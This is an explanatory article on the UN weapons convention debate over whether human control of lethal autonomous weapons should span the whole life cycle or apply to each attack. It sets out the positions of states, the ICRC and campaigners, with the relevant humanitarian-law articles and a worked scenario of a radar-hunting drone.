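# Should human control over autonomous weapons span the life cycle or apply at each attack?

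## What does human control over an autonomous weapon mean, and when can it be exercised?

A lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) is a weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. A person activates it, and its sensors and software then determine what it strikes, when and where. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) lists autonomous weapons among the means of warfare now routinely used in armed conflicts.

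Governments discuss these weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2013 the member states asked for an informal meeting of experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has continued the work since 2017. The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a text (Le Poidevin, Reuters, 2026). On 4 September 2026 the GGE adopted a report containing elements for a possible agreement.

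The governments agree that people must keep some control over these weapons, but disagree about when they should exercise it. The UK and Australia describe control as something that designers, testers, trainers and commanders build up across every stage of the weapon's life cycle, from design to the review after use. The United States' position is close to theirs. Austria, Brazil, Mexico, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots want human judgement tied to each specific attack.

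### The weapons in question

Paragraph 25 of the September report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) characterises LAWS. Its opening words, quoted in Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), cover one or more weapons that, combined with other technology, are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life as the result and no intervention by a human operator. A few hours before the adoption, the GGE's Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put the group's understanding of the paragraph on record. According to the United Nations transcript, the test is what a system can do, regardless of its primary function or the purpose it was designed for.

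The paragraph also excludes systems from the characterisation if the personnel planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack have themselves determined the specific target or specific group of targets. The Chair's example of such a group was a particular formation that the personnel had identified, so a specific column of tanks would qualify. Choosing only a category of targets, such as tanks, does not exclude a system that itself determines which objects within the category to engage.

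The same munition can therefore count as a LAWS or not, depending on how its users employ it. More important for the dispute over timing, a LAWS is by definition a weapon for which no human has picked the individual target, so "judgement in each attack" has to be about the kind of target, the area and period of operation, the civilians likely to be there, and the conditions for calling the weapon off.

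States disagreed about how much of this a person can settle beforehand. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the debate on 1 September, records an argument over a draft that would have required personnel to determine the moment of engagement as well as the target. Israel objected that determining the target is already the critical judgement. Norway wanted personnel to have determined the circumstances of the engagement too. Singapore replied that no state can do so, since the weather may change and the adversary may act, and that personnel can only take account of the circumstances they anticipate. By the same reasoning, any judgement a person makes before an autonomous weapon strikes is partly a forecast, whether it is made a year or ten minutes ahead, though more can go wrong in a year.

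### Who must decide what, and when

Both sides appeal to international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, and in particular to the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Article 49 defines an attack. Articles 36 and 57 assign different decisions to different people at different times.

| Duty | Who bears it | What they must do | When |
|---|---|---|---|
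| Legal review (Article 36) | The state | Determine whether use of a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances | During study, development, acquisition or adoption |
| Constant care (Article 57) | The parties to the conflict | Spare civilians and civilian objects | Throughout military operations |
| Precautions before an attack (Article 57) | Those who plan or decide on the attack | Do everything feasible to verify the target; choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm; hold back if that harm would be excessive | Before the attack |
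| Cancellation or suspension (Article 57) | Those who plan, decide on or carry out the attack | Stop if the target proves not to be military or the expected civilian harm proves excessive | Until the attack ends |

Article 36 is the strongest support for the life-cycle view because it requires a legal judgement at the very start, but the obligation is loose. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, point out that it prescribes no method, that no international body oversees the reviews, and that relatively few states were known to conduct them regularly. Lawyers still debate whether the duty binds states outside the Protocol. Türkiye, which is outside it, told the GGE on the day of adoption that it would review weapons in accordance with its own obligations.

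What a reviewer tests depends on the disputed question of whether a machine may apply the rules of targeting. A reviewer who assumes it may will test whether the machine can tell a military object from a civilian one, while a reviewer who assumes that only people may apply the rules will test whether the machine's features help or hinder its user in applying them. States also differ on whether the rules for conducting attacks belong in the review at all. The Netherlands has treated them as relevant, while the United States has held that they do not necessarily determine whether a weapon is lawful. The 2026 characterisation also makes review harder in practice. Sari observes on EJIL: Talk! that in a network of sensors, software and launchers, the combination that identifies and strikes a target may change with the circumstances. A review before deployment may therefore not have examined the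 combination that is eventually used.

Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or defence". It does not specify when an attack begins or ends, which matters a great deal for autonomous weapons. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report by SIPRI and the ICRC (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), takes the attack to start when someone activates the weapon. Its reason is that the weapon then directly endangers anyone or anything in its area that fits its target profile, the sensor-readable features that trigger it to strike. Others place the start later, when the weapon detects or selects a target. The United States argued in 2019 that firing a weapon once might be only part of an attack, and that activating it might not be an attack at all.

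Suppose a weapon destroys five vehicles in two hours, applying force to each in a separate engagement. If activation starts the attack, the five engagements may form one attack, and one set of judgements before launch covers them all, subject to the duty to cancel. If every selection of a target starts a new attack, there are five attacks, and the law would seem to require a fresh assessment at the points where the weapon acts without a human. Requiring judgement "in each attack" can therefore be a modest demand or nearly rule out such weapons, depending on how "attack" is defined, which the treaty leaves open. Article 51 of the Protocol sets at least one limit. An attacker may not treat separate and distinct military objectives in a city or village as a single one, so a commander cannot declare a whole town one target and send a weapon to attack the objectives in it one by one.

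It is also unclear when an attack ends. Boulanin and colleagues (2021) suggest that it could end when the weapon shuts down, runs out of munitions or stops searching. They add that new instructions, such as an altered target profile, might begin a new attack and so require a new legal assessment.

The two sides' readings of the law come closest to conflict over Article 57. Some states and experts infer from constant care, and from the duty to cancel or suspend, that a person must supervise the weapon and be able to stop it. Others answer that the article requires only what is feasible, and that a general requirement of supervision might outlaw "fire and forget" missiles, which armed forces have long used and cannot recall after launch. This objection has more force against a rule of permanent supervision than against one that varies with the risk. Most states seem to favour something like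 the second rule, under which the assessment has to be made closer in time to the use of force as the surroundings become more changeable and civilians are more likely to be present. The GGE's chair noted in 2020 that states wanted human involvement "reasonably temporally proximate to an attack", but nobody has specified how many minutes or hours that means.

### Three kinds of control

The 2020 report by SIPRI and the ICRC grew out of a two-day workshop in Stockholm, where experts worked through fictional uses of autonomous weapons on land, at sea and in the air. The experts disagreed about whether better technology could one day take over the judgements that IHL requires, but they agreed on three kinds of practical control that users need in relation to an attack. Boulanin and colleagues describe each kind and when people can exercise it.

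Control over the weapon's parameters begins in design, when engineers limit the types of target, narrow the target profile and build in fail-safes, such as a mechanism that shuts the weapon down outside a set area. Before activation, users set the area and duration of the mission. For objects that are military by nature, such as warships or incoming missiles, these limits may bring a user close to reasonable certainty. But a bridge or a house may be a lawful target in the morning and a civilian object by the afternoon, with no change that a sensor would detect, and a soldier who surrenders becomes protected at once. Parameters alone cannot account for such changes, and they do not replace the user's own weighing of civilian harm against military advantage.

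People control the weapon's environment mostly at the time of use. They declare an exclusion zone at sea, put up barriers and warnings on land, or confine the weapon to places without civilians. Armed forces already do this with sea mines, anti-vehicle mines and air defence systems. These measures work poorly in towns, where nobody can reliably keep civilians out, and an adversary may interfere with them anywhere. The user must still judge whether the attack is lawful, even if the area is empty.

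Most people take "human control" to mean control through human–machine interaction, in which an operator watches the weapon at work and can veto a strike, take over or switch the system off. The operator exercises this control during use, but engineers must first provide a communication link and an intelligible display, and the armed forces must train the operator. Operators lose attention over long periods, come to trust the machine too much, and have no time to think when defending against a salvo of missiles. An enemy can also jam the link. A person who approves the machine's proposals without scrutiny adds little control, and Boulanin and colleagues describe such arrangements as autonomous weapons "masquerading as remote-controlled systems".

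Supervision also takes more people than one might expect. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for a safe ratio of humans to machines:

N_h = N_v + N_p + 1

N_h is the number of humans needed, including one safety officer, N_v is the number of vehicles, and N_p is the number of payloads they carry. Two drones with one payload each would need five people, and a swarm of a hundred such drones would need 201. This suggests that anyone who wants to use swarms will have to rely heavily on the other two kinds of control, or not use a swarm where those are not enough.

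Boulanin and colleagues conclude that most foreseeable uses call for all three kinds at once, in proportions that vary with the weapon, the surroundings and the user. They object to treating every stage of the life cycle as equally important, and hold that human involvement at earlier stages cannot substitute for control at the point of use. They argue for working out what a user needs in a specific attack and deriving the requirements for design, testing and training from that. The ICRC is a party to the dispute, so its co-authorship calls for some caution. But the argument rests on the premise that conditions change after testing, which the life-cycle camp has no reason to deny.

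The International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, a group of independent researchers, drew a simpler division in its 2019 report *Focus on Human Control*. It separated control by design, which engineers build into the weapon, from control in use, which operators and commanders exercise when they employ it. The panel classifies control by when it is exercised, whereas the SIPRI–ICRC division classifies it by what is controlled. Control over parameters therefore belongs to both of the panel's categories, while control over the environment belongs almost entirely to use, because engineers cannot keep civilians out of the area where a weapon is used. The panel's division is especially helpful for human–machine interaction because it separates providing a stop button from deciding to press it. Stopping a weapon requires both the button and someone watching. The ICRC made a similar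 point to the GGE in 2019, when it argued that "control in design" would not be enough by itself, given how variable real operating environments are.

The campaigners' own concept, meaningful human control, also begins before the attack. It requires people to understand, direct and limit the use of force. The British group Article 36 (2016) proposed key elements that include timely human judgement and the potential for timely intervention, but also predictable, reliable and transparent technology, which only developers and testers can supply. Advocates of judgement in each attack are therefore asking for it in addition to life-cycle control.

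### How much human involvement the law requires

SIPRI next examined whether IHL already requires that additional element. In 2021, Boulanin and colleagues concluded that IHL provides no general rule on the type and degree of human involvement, but they derived three conditions for lawful use. People must be able to reliably foresee the weapon's effects, limit those effects while it operates, and trace what happened back to the people responsible. Testing and legal review serve mainly the first condition, and Boulanin and colleagues consider them critical but insufficient. A user can still send a well-tested weapon into unpredictable surroundings.

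They found that two conceptions of IHL lie behind the missing rule. Under the first, the law regulates effects, so an armed force may combine humans and machines as it likes provided that the results are lawful. Under the second, the law also requires human beings to do the evaluating. In national papers from around 2020, Israel, Russia and the United States leaned towards the first conception, while Switzerland, and Venezuela on behalf of the Non-Aligned Movement, leaned towards the second. Australia, Germany and the UK stood between them, holding that only humans bear the responsibility but that they may, and perhaps should, rely on machines where this reduces unlawful harm. The groupings are not strict, since Germany also signed a joint paper with Austria, Brazil, Mexico and others that stressed judgements only humans can make.

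With present technology, the two conceptions often lead to the same precautions, because machines perform poorly in crowded and changing places and people have to compensate. If machines improve, the first view would allow supervision to lapse wherever they perform well enough, while the second would still require a person to make the judgement, however good the machines become. More test data cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about the purpose of the law.

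In January 2024, SIPRI looked for common ground by bringing together government lawyers, policy advisers and other experts to discuss two fictional loitering munitions (weapons that circle over an area in search of a target), one for use against armour and the other against people. Bruun (2024) reports in *Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the participants seemed to agree that targeting decisions ultimately lie with humans. They differed over which targets, surroundings and data-processing methods to allow. The participants were invited experts speaking off the record, so their agreement commits no government. Bruun proposes basing regulation on human agency, understood as the ability to reasonably anticipate and control a weapon's behaviour and effects. That definition does not specify when the anticipating must happen, so governments on either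 side of the life-cycle debate could accept it.

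## What does control across the life cycle consist of, and is it enough?

Governments that favour control across the life cycle have explained it mostly in working papers for the GGE. In August 2018, the UK submitted *Human Machine Touchpoints*, on human control over weapon development and targeting cycles. France and the United States submitted papers to the same session on human–machine interaction in the development, deployment and use of these weapons (both are listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*). Australia followed in March 2019 with a paper on its "system of control".

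Armed forces already control ordinary weapons across the life cycle. Sanders (2024), in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, gives the example of a soldier firing a rifle. Before the shot, a government has decided to acquire that rifle, others have checked that it performs as expected and meets legal standards, the soldier has learned its limitations, and commanders have restricted when anyone may fire it. The soldier's decision to fire comes last. With an autonomous weapon, no one makes that last decision about the individual target, so the earlier decisions have to make up for it.

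### The British and Australian schemes

In 2022 the UK proposed that the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) write a manual on applying international humanitarian law at each stage of a weapon's life. The outline in the United Kingdom's *Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) document* (2022) adapts a diagram from the GGE's 2018 report. Australia's system of control has nine stages. *Meaningful human command* (Devitt, 2023) condenses them into five groups, with evaluation after use applying to all five.

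| Point in the life cycle | UK outline (2022) | Australia's system of control (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Politicians, officials and military leaders decide whether they need autonomy and set policy for it | Government direction, law, human rights and social values constrain the technology from its inception |
| Design | Project teams set requirements and constraints, and how much each person in the chain of authority must understand | Designers settle the functions, intended theatres of use, safeguards and human–machine interface |
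| Testing | Evaluators check the weapon against its requirements and decide what failure rate to accept | Testers verify the software, measure reliability and identify limitations |
| Legal review | Reviewers set the limits of approval and consider whether a system that learns needs a new review | Reviewers carry out the Article 36 review before acceptance |
| Training and planning | Operators learn how far to trust the weapon; planners draft rules of engagement, the orders on when to use force | Personnel receive technical and legal training, with further certification before deployment |
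| Deployment and use | Commanders set limits for the mission and decide when to abort | The government approves deployment; the military sets the weapon's parameters and issues targeting permissions and rules of engagement |
| Afterwards | Analysts assess the damage and whether the weapon worked as intended | The armed forces evaluate the use of force and keep an auditable record of decisions |

Control builds up because each stage restricts the later ones. If reviewers approve a weapon only for use against armoured vehicles in open country, the rules of engagement must repeat that restriction, instructors must teach it, and a commander may narrow the permitted use for a particular mission but not widen it. Findings must also be passed on. A tester who discovers that the sensor mistakes tractors for armoured vehicles in fog has added no control until the commander hears of it. Omissions carry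 over too, since testers who check a weapon against its requirements will probably miss whatever the requirements leave out.

The Australian paper describes how a state already regulates its use of force, whereas the British outline consists mostly of questions for the GGE to answer. One of these questions, "Where must human control be present or absent", is the matter in dispute. Australia also separates the government's decision to deploy a weapon from the later decision to employ it, while the UK puts both under one heading.

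The two papers may also differ on what must happen after deployment. Sanders reads Australia's concept as allowing a fully autonomous weapon, given the right design choices and deployment controls, to carry out lethal strikes lawfully with no human intervention after the decision to deploy it. The United Kingdom's 2022 outline states that proportionality requires the person who decides on an attack to understand its context and object, and that nobody can transfer the duty to take precautions to a system. A designer cannot understand the context of an attack that nobody has yet planned, so the British version of life-cycle control seems to include at least one judgement about the attack itself. How much the two countries differ on this depends on how long the weapon operates after deployment.

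In 2024 the UK moved even closer to the campaigners' vocabulary by accepting, in its *Input to UN Secretary-General's Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, that human involvement must result in "meaningful human control". It added that the context determines the type and timing of that involvement.

### Judgement or control?

The United States uses many of the same measures but describes their purpose differently. Defense Department Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department revised the directive in January 2023 and kept that standard.

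Under the 2023 text, senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, in addition to the legal reviews. Developers must verify the hardware and software and test the weapon under realistic conditions, including against adversaries who adapt. The weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or obtain further instructions. Operators must have training and an interface they can readily understand. However, the word "appropriate" sets no fixed minimum of human involvement.

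According to the United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment, and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), the directive was deliberately written to permit weapons that make targeting "decisions". The machine itself does not have to assess whether a target is a military objective, because people can ensure lawful use in other ways.

*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020), a case study of the directive, reports two reasons why American officials prefer "judgment" to "control". They find "control" too restrictive because it may suggest a tool that depends on constant human input. They also argue that control does not guarantee judgment. An operator may control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise hardly any judgment if they only approve its recommendations by reflex.

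This second argument is sound, but it also applies in reverse. An hour after launch, a commander may correctly judge that a strike has become unlawful but have no way to stop it.

The UK tried to connect the two terms at the GGE's session of 31 August to 4 September 2026. According to the United Nations transcript, it supported changing "human judgement and control" in the draft to "control and human judgement". In its view, people use judgement to implement the law, and control measures put those judgements into effect. For example, after a planner makes the assessments that Article 57 requires, the armed forces apply them by restricting the weapon itself, how it is used and the environment it is used in. The British delegate warned that focusing too narrowly on responsibility at "a single point in the lifecycle" would overlook governance and controls that help armed forces act lawfully.

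Japan supported the link between judgement and measures of control. Pakistan objected to the new word order because "control" without "human" before it might suggest that a machine could control itself. Its delegate pointed out that only people would set the area, the duration and the target profile. The disagreement about wording seems manageable, since a boundary in the weapon's software can restrain it when nobody is watching, but only if a person decided to put it there. The British formula leaves open the harder question of which measures must still be available if the judgement changes after launch.

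### Control in the targeting process

Merel Ekelhof (2019), in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, supports distributed control by examining how armed forces actually choose and strike targets. Commanders set objectives, and their staff develop targets, match weapons to them and estimate civilian harm. Commanders then assign forces, crews plan and fly the mission, and analysts assess the results. A pilot may release a guided bomb on coordinates supplied by others without ever seeing the target. If this counts as human control, control over an autonomous weapon need not rest with the last person in the chain either.

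The comparison only partly supports the life-cycle view. Staff who plan an air strike work on a particular operation with current intelligence, which an engineer writing software years earlier does not have. Ekelhof's account is therefore good evidence that several people can share control over an attack, but weaker evidence that designers and testers can exercise that control for them.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) give a philosophical account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They propose two conditions, neither of which requires a person to steer the system while it acts:

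- **Tracking**: the system must be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
- **Tracing**: its behaviour must lead back to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands its capabilities and possible effects, and who recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible.

Good design can help satisfy both conditions, which is why they suit the life-cycle view. Tracking is still hard to satisfy. Suppose a commander sends a weapon against trucks because they carry ammunition, but the drivers unload it and pick up refugees. If the weapon strikes the trucks anyway, it is no longer responding to the commander's reason, however thoroughly engineers tested it. To satisfy the condition, either the weapon must detect the change or the people responsible must have limited the mission so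 that such a change is very unlikely to matter.

### Responsibility spread over many people

Tracing is relevant to the common objection that life-cycle control spreads responsibility so widely that nobody may hold it. Sanders, who is broadly sympathetic to the Australian approach, counts this among its main risks. Each participant may assume that legal compliance is somebody else's problem, and the human tendency to trust machines makes this worse. The tester relies on the engineer, the reviewer relies on the tester, and the commander relies on a certificate that depends on all three.

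In its 2024 submission, the United Kingdom replies that the life-cycle approach does not shift command accountability to developers. Developers have to supply a capability that users can rely on, but after deployment, trained operators and commanders at every level responsible for the campaign are accountable. The state also remains responsible for unlawful use of its weapons.

This reply identifies who must answer for a strike, but does not ensure that this person knew enough. The necessary knowledge may be split between an engineer who understands the sensor's weaknesses and a commander who knows the ground where the weapon will be used. Nobody would then meet the tracing condition, even though an officer is responsible under the chain of command. Blaming that officer for a defect they had no means of discovering would be unfair and would do little to prevent another accident.

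Devitt proposes an "advance control directive" that might close part of this gap. It is modelled on the directives that patients write about their future medical care. A commander would specify the missions and conditions for which an autonomous system is authorised. The directive would also separate functions designed by the manufacturer from behaviour authorised by the commander, and require records for later review. The commander who signs it would need intimate knowledge of the system, gained partly through many hours of simulation, and more senior commanders would need to understand its main decision points. Lawyers and technical experts would help prepare the directive.

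The proposal answers the objection better than a general assurance of accountability does, because one named person would understand both the machine and the mission. But it takes a lot of time and training, so armed forces that want autonomy for its speed may be tempted to treat the signature as a formality.

### Circumstances that designers did not foresee

Even a well-informed signatory has to rely on predictions. The campaign group Article 36 raised this problem in its November 2020 *Letter to the UK government*. The group accepted that human–machine interaction matters throughout the life cycle, but was concerned that the UK's approach might focus too heavily on early research and development. It wanted more attention to control over "actual, specific battlefield decisions".

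The Ministry of Defence (2021) replied that British weapons would always operate under human control, and that work on human–machine interaction had to cover the whole life cycle, starting with development. It did not explain how this control would work in a particular attack.

Article 36's *New UK government position on autonomous weapons* criticised the UK's later policy for again failing to mention control over the duration and area of a weapon's operation, or understanding of its target profiles. The UK's 2024 submission includes time and the physical environment, but as factors that shape human involvement rather than limits that users must set.

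Exercising control when an attack is planned, rather than when the weapon is designed, does not fully answer the objection. Under a Dutch proposal known as the "wider loop", commanders exercise meaningful human control when they plan an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) consider this overly permissive. But they are equally critical of any single formula for all weapons and uses, which they expect to be either too permissive or too restrictive. Their criticism therefore also counts against requiring the same close supervision for a missile-defence system at sea and a drone over a town.

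Sanders's more substantial reply in defence of the life-cycle view is that designers do not have to foresee every strike. They can recognise that a weapon will be unable to make certain assessments, and prevent its use where those assessments matter. For example, the military value of a target changes with time, place and the wider course of the fighting. A control set during programming or deployment can rule out strikes where nobody can adequately assess such changes. Legal review can impose the same kind of restriction. Devitt and Copeland (2021), in *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence*, describe a review as covering the weapon's normal or expected use, and add that users must be reasonably confident about how it will operate before they deploy it.

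This reply works if the people or the machine can tell when they have reached an excluded situation. In Devitt's example, a ground vehicle's sensor reports 95 per cent confidence that an enemy truck is ahead. The figure measures how well the object fits the model's criteria, which may not match reality. An adversary could produce the same reading with cardboard cut-outs of wheels, and fog might lead the system to classify every vehicle as a truck. Devitt acknowledges that it can be very hard to predict when a system's readings will be untrustworthy. An exclusion based on place or time, such as a ban on use in towns, is more reliable because the commander can check it without trusting the sensor.

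The schemes also lack standards for deciding when performance is good enough. Testers can measure how often a bullet hits a target at a given distance, but for an autonomous weapon they must also decide how reliably it should recognise its targets and whether it can abort when something else enters the blast area. Sanders reports that Australian officials, academics and industry representatives at a University of Queensland conference concluded that the system of control needed such standards. They also thought that somebody must determine which legal rules depend so heavily on context that people have to apply them in real time, with or without the help of machines. The Australian approach therefore leads to the same question that advocates of judgement in each attack start with.

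Australia's government argued in 2019 that no specific ban was necessary at that time if states upheld existing law. But Devitt and Copeland note that a Senate committee was not convinced in 2015 that existing law and arms control agreements should be the only regulation, and recommended supporting international efforts to establish a regulatory regime.

### Care and capacity

At the 2026 session, Pakistan objected to a draft that would have allowed people to control a weapon directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" that its use would comply with IHL, given the anticipated effects of the attack. According to the United Nations transcript, Pakistan was concerned that the determination might replace control. A state could meet the requirement by deciding in good faith that an attack would be lawful, however little it could constrain the weapon afterwards.

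Pakistan welcomed an American suggestion that people should give effect to their judgements through direct or indirect control, including measures taken before use. It thought the two sides might be closer than they appeared, but that they differed on what "giving effect" requires. If it means only that personnel act with care and diligence, a diligent commander has done enough regardless of what the system could do. The delegate distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, the ability to act.

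The distinction shows a weakness in the American standard and in any version of life-cycle control that consists only of procedures. Everyone involved can follow the procedures carefully and still leave the commander unable to act on a correct judgement.

Defenders of the life-cycle view can answer that much of IHL itself sets standards of conduct. Commanders must take feasible precautions and are judged by what they could reasonably know, not by whether the attack turned out as planned. Singapore added that in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds, nobody could meaningfully intervene during the operation.

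This reply is fair when the threat moves too fast for anyone to intervene, but less convincing when the state's own choices prevent intervention. A state that designs a long-endurance weapon without a communication link makes cancelling an attack infeasible years in advance, and even a careful commander cannot restore that ability. Life-cycle control should prevent this by requiring designers to preserve the means for commanders to act on the judgements they will foreseeably have to make.

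Norway proposed wording under which people could exercise control directly or indirectly and at different stages of the life cycle, but would have to remain able to put their judgements into effect, including when changing circumstances required a reassessment. Norway explained that this would not mean constant direct control. If the law requires a judgement at a certain moment, people must be able to apply it to the weapon then. On this reading, a state could still fire a missile it cannot recall, provided the law required no new judgement during the flight. A state using a weapon that searches a road for several hours would need either a way to intervene or limits tight enough to keep the original judgement valid until the weapon stopped.

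## What would human judgement in each attack require, and can it be done?

Whether a judgement made before launch stays valid depends on what the weapon may strike, for how long and over how large an area. Limits on these three factors are the basis of the ICRC's case for judgement in each attack.

### The ICRC's case

The ICRC explains its reasoning in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: Selected Issues*, a position paper of December 2025. The argument has six steps:

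1. People must apply the law. Article 57 addresses several precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", so commanders must determine whether an attack is lawful, and they remain accountable for the answer. Machines may carry out technical tasks but cannot make that determination.
2. The user of an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, when or where, because that depends on what its sensors detect after activation.
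3. The user must therefore assess every strike the weapon could make, throughout the area and period in which it is active, and allow for changes that they can reasonably foresee.
4. Nobody can do this if the possible outcomes are too many or too varied.
5. New rules should therefore restrict these weapons to objects that are military by nature and to situations without civilians or civilian objects. They should also limit duration, area and scale, including the number of engagements. As far as feasible, a person must be able to supervise the weapon and deactivate it in time. Where that is not feasible, the weapon must be able to destroy or neutralise itself.
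6. States should ban weapons whose effects users cannot understand, predict and explain, and weapons that target people.

The first three steps need only one contested premise, that people must make the legal assessment themselves. The fifth goes beyond current law. A commander may lawfully attack a target even if civilians are likely to die, as long as the expected harm is not excessive in relation to the military advantage. The ICRC would keep autonomous weapons away from civilians altogether, because a commander who does not know which object the weapon will strike can hardly estimate how many civilians will be next to it. It acknowledges in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that some of its proposals add to existing law.

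The restriction on targets has a similar basis. A weapon that recognises a type of military submarine by its sonar signature is unlikely to attack a merchant ship, but one that targets utility trucks taken over by enemy soldiers may well hit similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. People are harder still to classify. A soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look much the same to a sensor as one preparing to fire, and states disagree on whether a white flag means surrender or a wish to negotiate.

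The ICRC's position paper also argues that choosing an autonomous weapon too fast for a person to stop does not in itself excuse an armed force from taking feasible precautions. If another weapon would have allowed a person to intervene, and using it was feasible, the law may require the armed force to choose that one. This argument is strong because Article 57 covers the choice of weapon as well as its use, but it has little effect where every suitable weapon is equally fast.

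According to the United Nations transcript, the ICRC told the GGE on 1 September 2026 that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, by anticipating, directing and limiting them. The ICRC added that the law does not always require people to control the weapon itself directly. A short mission and a narrow target profile can help control the effects with nobody operating the weapon. The ICRC insisted, however, that the measures of control in the GGE's draft apply to every autonomous weapon, though details such as the size of the area will vary.

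Armed forces already observe many of these limits. The ICRC reports that militaries typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and that operators supervise almost all of these weapons in real time. Judgement in each attack is feasible for such uses. The ICRC is worried about the trend towards swarms, loitering munitions, and use against more kinds of targets and in more kinds of surroundings.

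### Austria, Brazil and Mexico

In 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a treaty to ensure meaningful human control over the critical functions of weapons, which are selecting and engaging targets. The advocacy organisation Human Rights Watch reports this proposal in a review of national positions and lists Mexico among 30 countries that had called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

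By September 2026 the three governments were mainly trying to keep the GGE's draft from becoming weaker. Austria described the revised text of 3 September as "a minimum basis for us to move forward", according to the United Nations transcript, and regretted the loss of a paragraph on manufacturing and other issues. Earlier that week, it had proposed that the assessments people must make also cover the risk of harm to civilians.

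Brazil considered the same text acceptable but warned that deleting it wholesale or diluting it further would be untenable. A year earlier, Brazil had delivered the *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) on behalf of 39 parties to the convention, including Austria and Mexico.

Mexico's requests on 2 September concerned the stages before an attack. In the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026), a transcript of that day's debate, Mexico called for legal reviews that identify in advance the conditions for lawful use, and for tests that reflect the unpredictability of real combat. It also welcomed requirements that weapons be predictable, explainable and traceable. Mexico evidently sees these measures as a precondition for judgement in each attack. A commander cannot anticipate the effects of a weapon tested only in easy conditions.

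### Meaningful human control

Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, in a paper on British policy that called for such control over individual attacks. The researcher Heather Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36 developed the case in a 2016 briefing for CCW delegates. They argued that IHL requires commanders to apply legal judgement to each attack. An attack may include several uses of force, but it must be limited in space and time so that the commander can know the circumstances. If states stretch the concept of an attack to suit machines that operate longer and over larger areas, each human judgement will cover more events and become less meaningful.

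Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) called for human judgement about whether to use lethal force "in a specific instance", partly because people can interpret subtle cues such as tone of voice and body language. This requirement may be more demanding than control over an attack, since an "instance" could mean a single engagement.

Human Rights Watch's present demands are closer to the ICRC's. Its *Opening Statement to Oireachtas Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), addressed to a committee of the Irish parliament, called for a treaty that would ban systems that inherently operate without meaningful human control and systems that target people. The treaty would regulate all others. Users would have to be able to understand how a system works, predict the outcome of its actions and limit where and for how long it operates. Its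 *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement of 1 September, also urged states to keep the provisions that only a human may change a weapon's target and mission parameters and that people must be able to deactivate the weapon.

Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that accountability is meaningful only if people have meaningful control over the weapon, and that such control requires a functional understanding of it. The coalition also wants the measures for earlier stages of the life cycle to become binding rules.

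The campaigners go further than the ICRC in two respects. First, they want a separate ban on any system that inherently lacks meaningful human control, whereas the ICRC's corresponding ban depends on whether users can understand, predict and explain the weapon's effects. The campaigners' ban might therefore cover a predictable weapon that nobody can deactivate, even if the ICRC's did not. Second, they rely more on human rights. Human Rights Watch argues that killing by a machine violates human dignity because the machine cannot understand the value of a life, an objection that better sensors would not resolve. The ICRC also considers weapons that target people ethically unacceptable, but in its position paper it argues mainly from IHL.

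### A weapon that searches for radars

*Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* (2026), by Maria Belen Lopez Conte of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, compiles realistic situations for analysing autonomous weapons. A simpler case with invented figures is enough to compare the approaches.

Suppose a commander wants to open a corridor through enemy air defences. An uncrewed aircraft carrying four missiles will circle over a 10-by-10-kilometre square for three hours and fire at emissions that match one type of military radar. Intelligence officers believe the square contains six such radars, one of them beside a village of 400 people. An operator with a data link can call off a strike until ten seconds before impact. After 90 minutes, 200 displaced people stop for the night in a field 60 metres from another of the radars.

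| Approach | Before launch | During the flight | After the displaced people arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-cycle control | Testers confirm that the sensor can distinguish this radar from civilian ones; reviewers approve the conditions of use; the commander applies them and sets limits for the mission | The operator provides whatever supervision the commander thinks the law requires, possibly none | The operator calls off the strike if they know of the change and can act; otherwise the earlier limits must suffice |
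| ICRC | In addition, the commander excludes the village from the area, assesses a strike on each remaining radar and limits the number of strikes | The operator supervises the weapon and keeps information up to date as far as feasible | The operator suspends the strike or deactivates the weapon |
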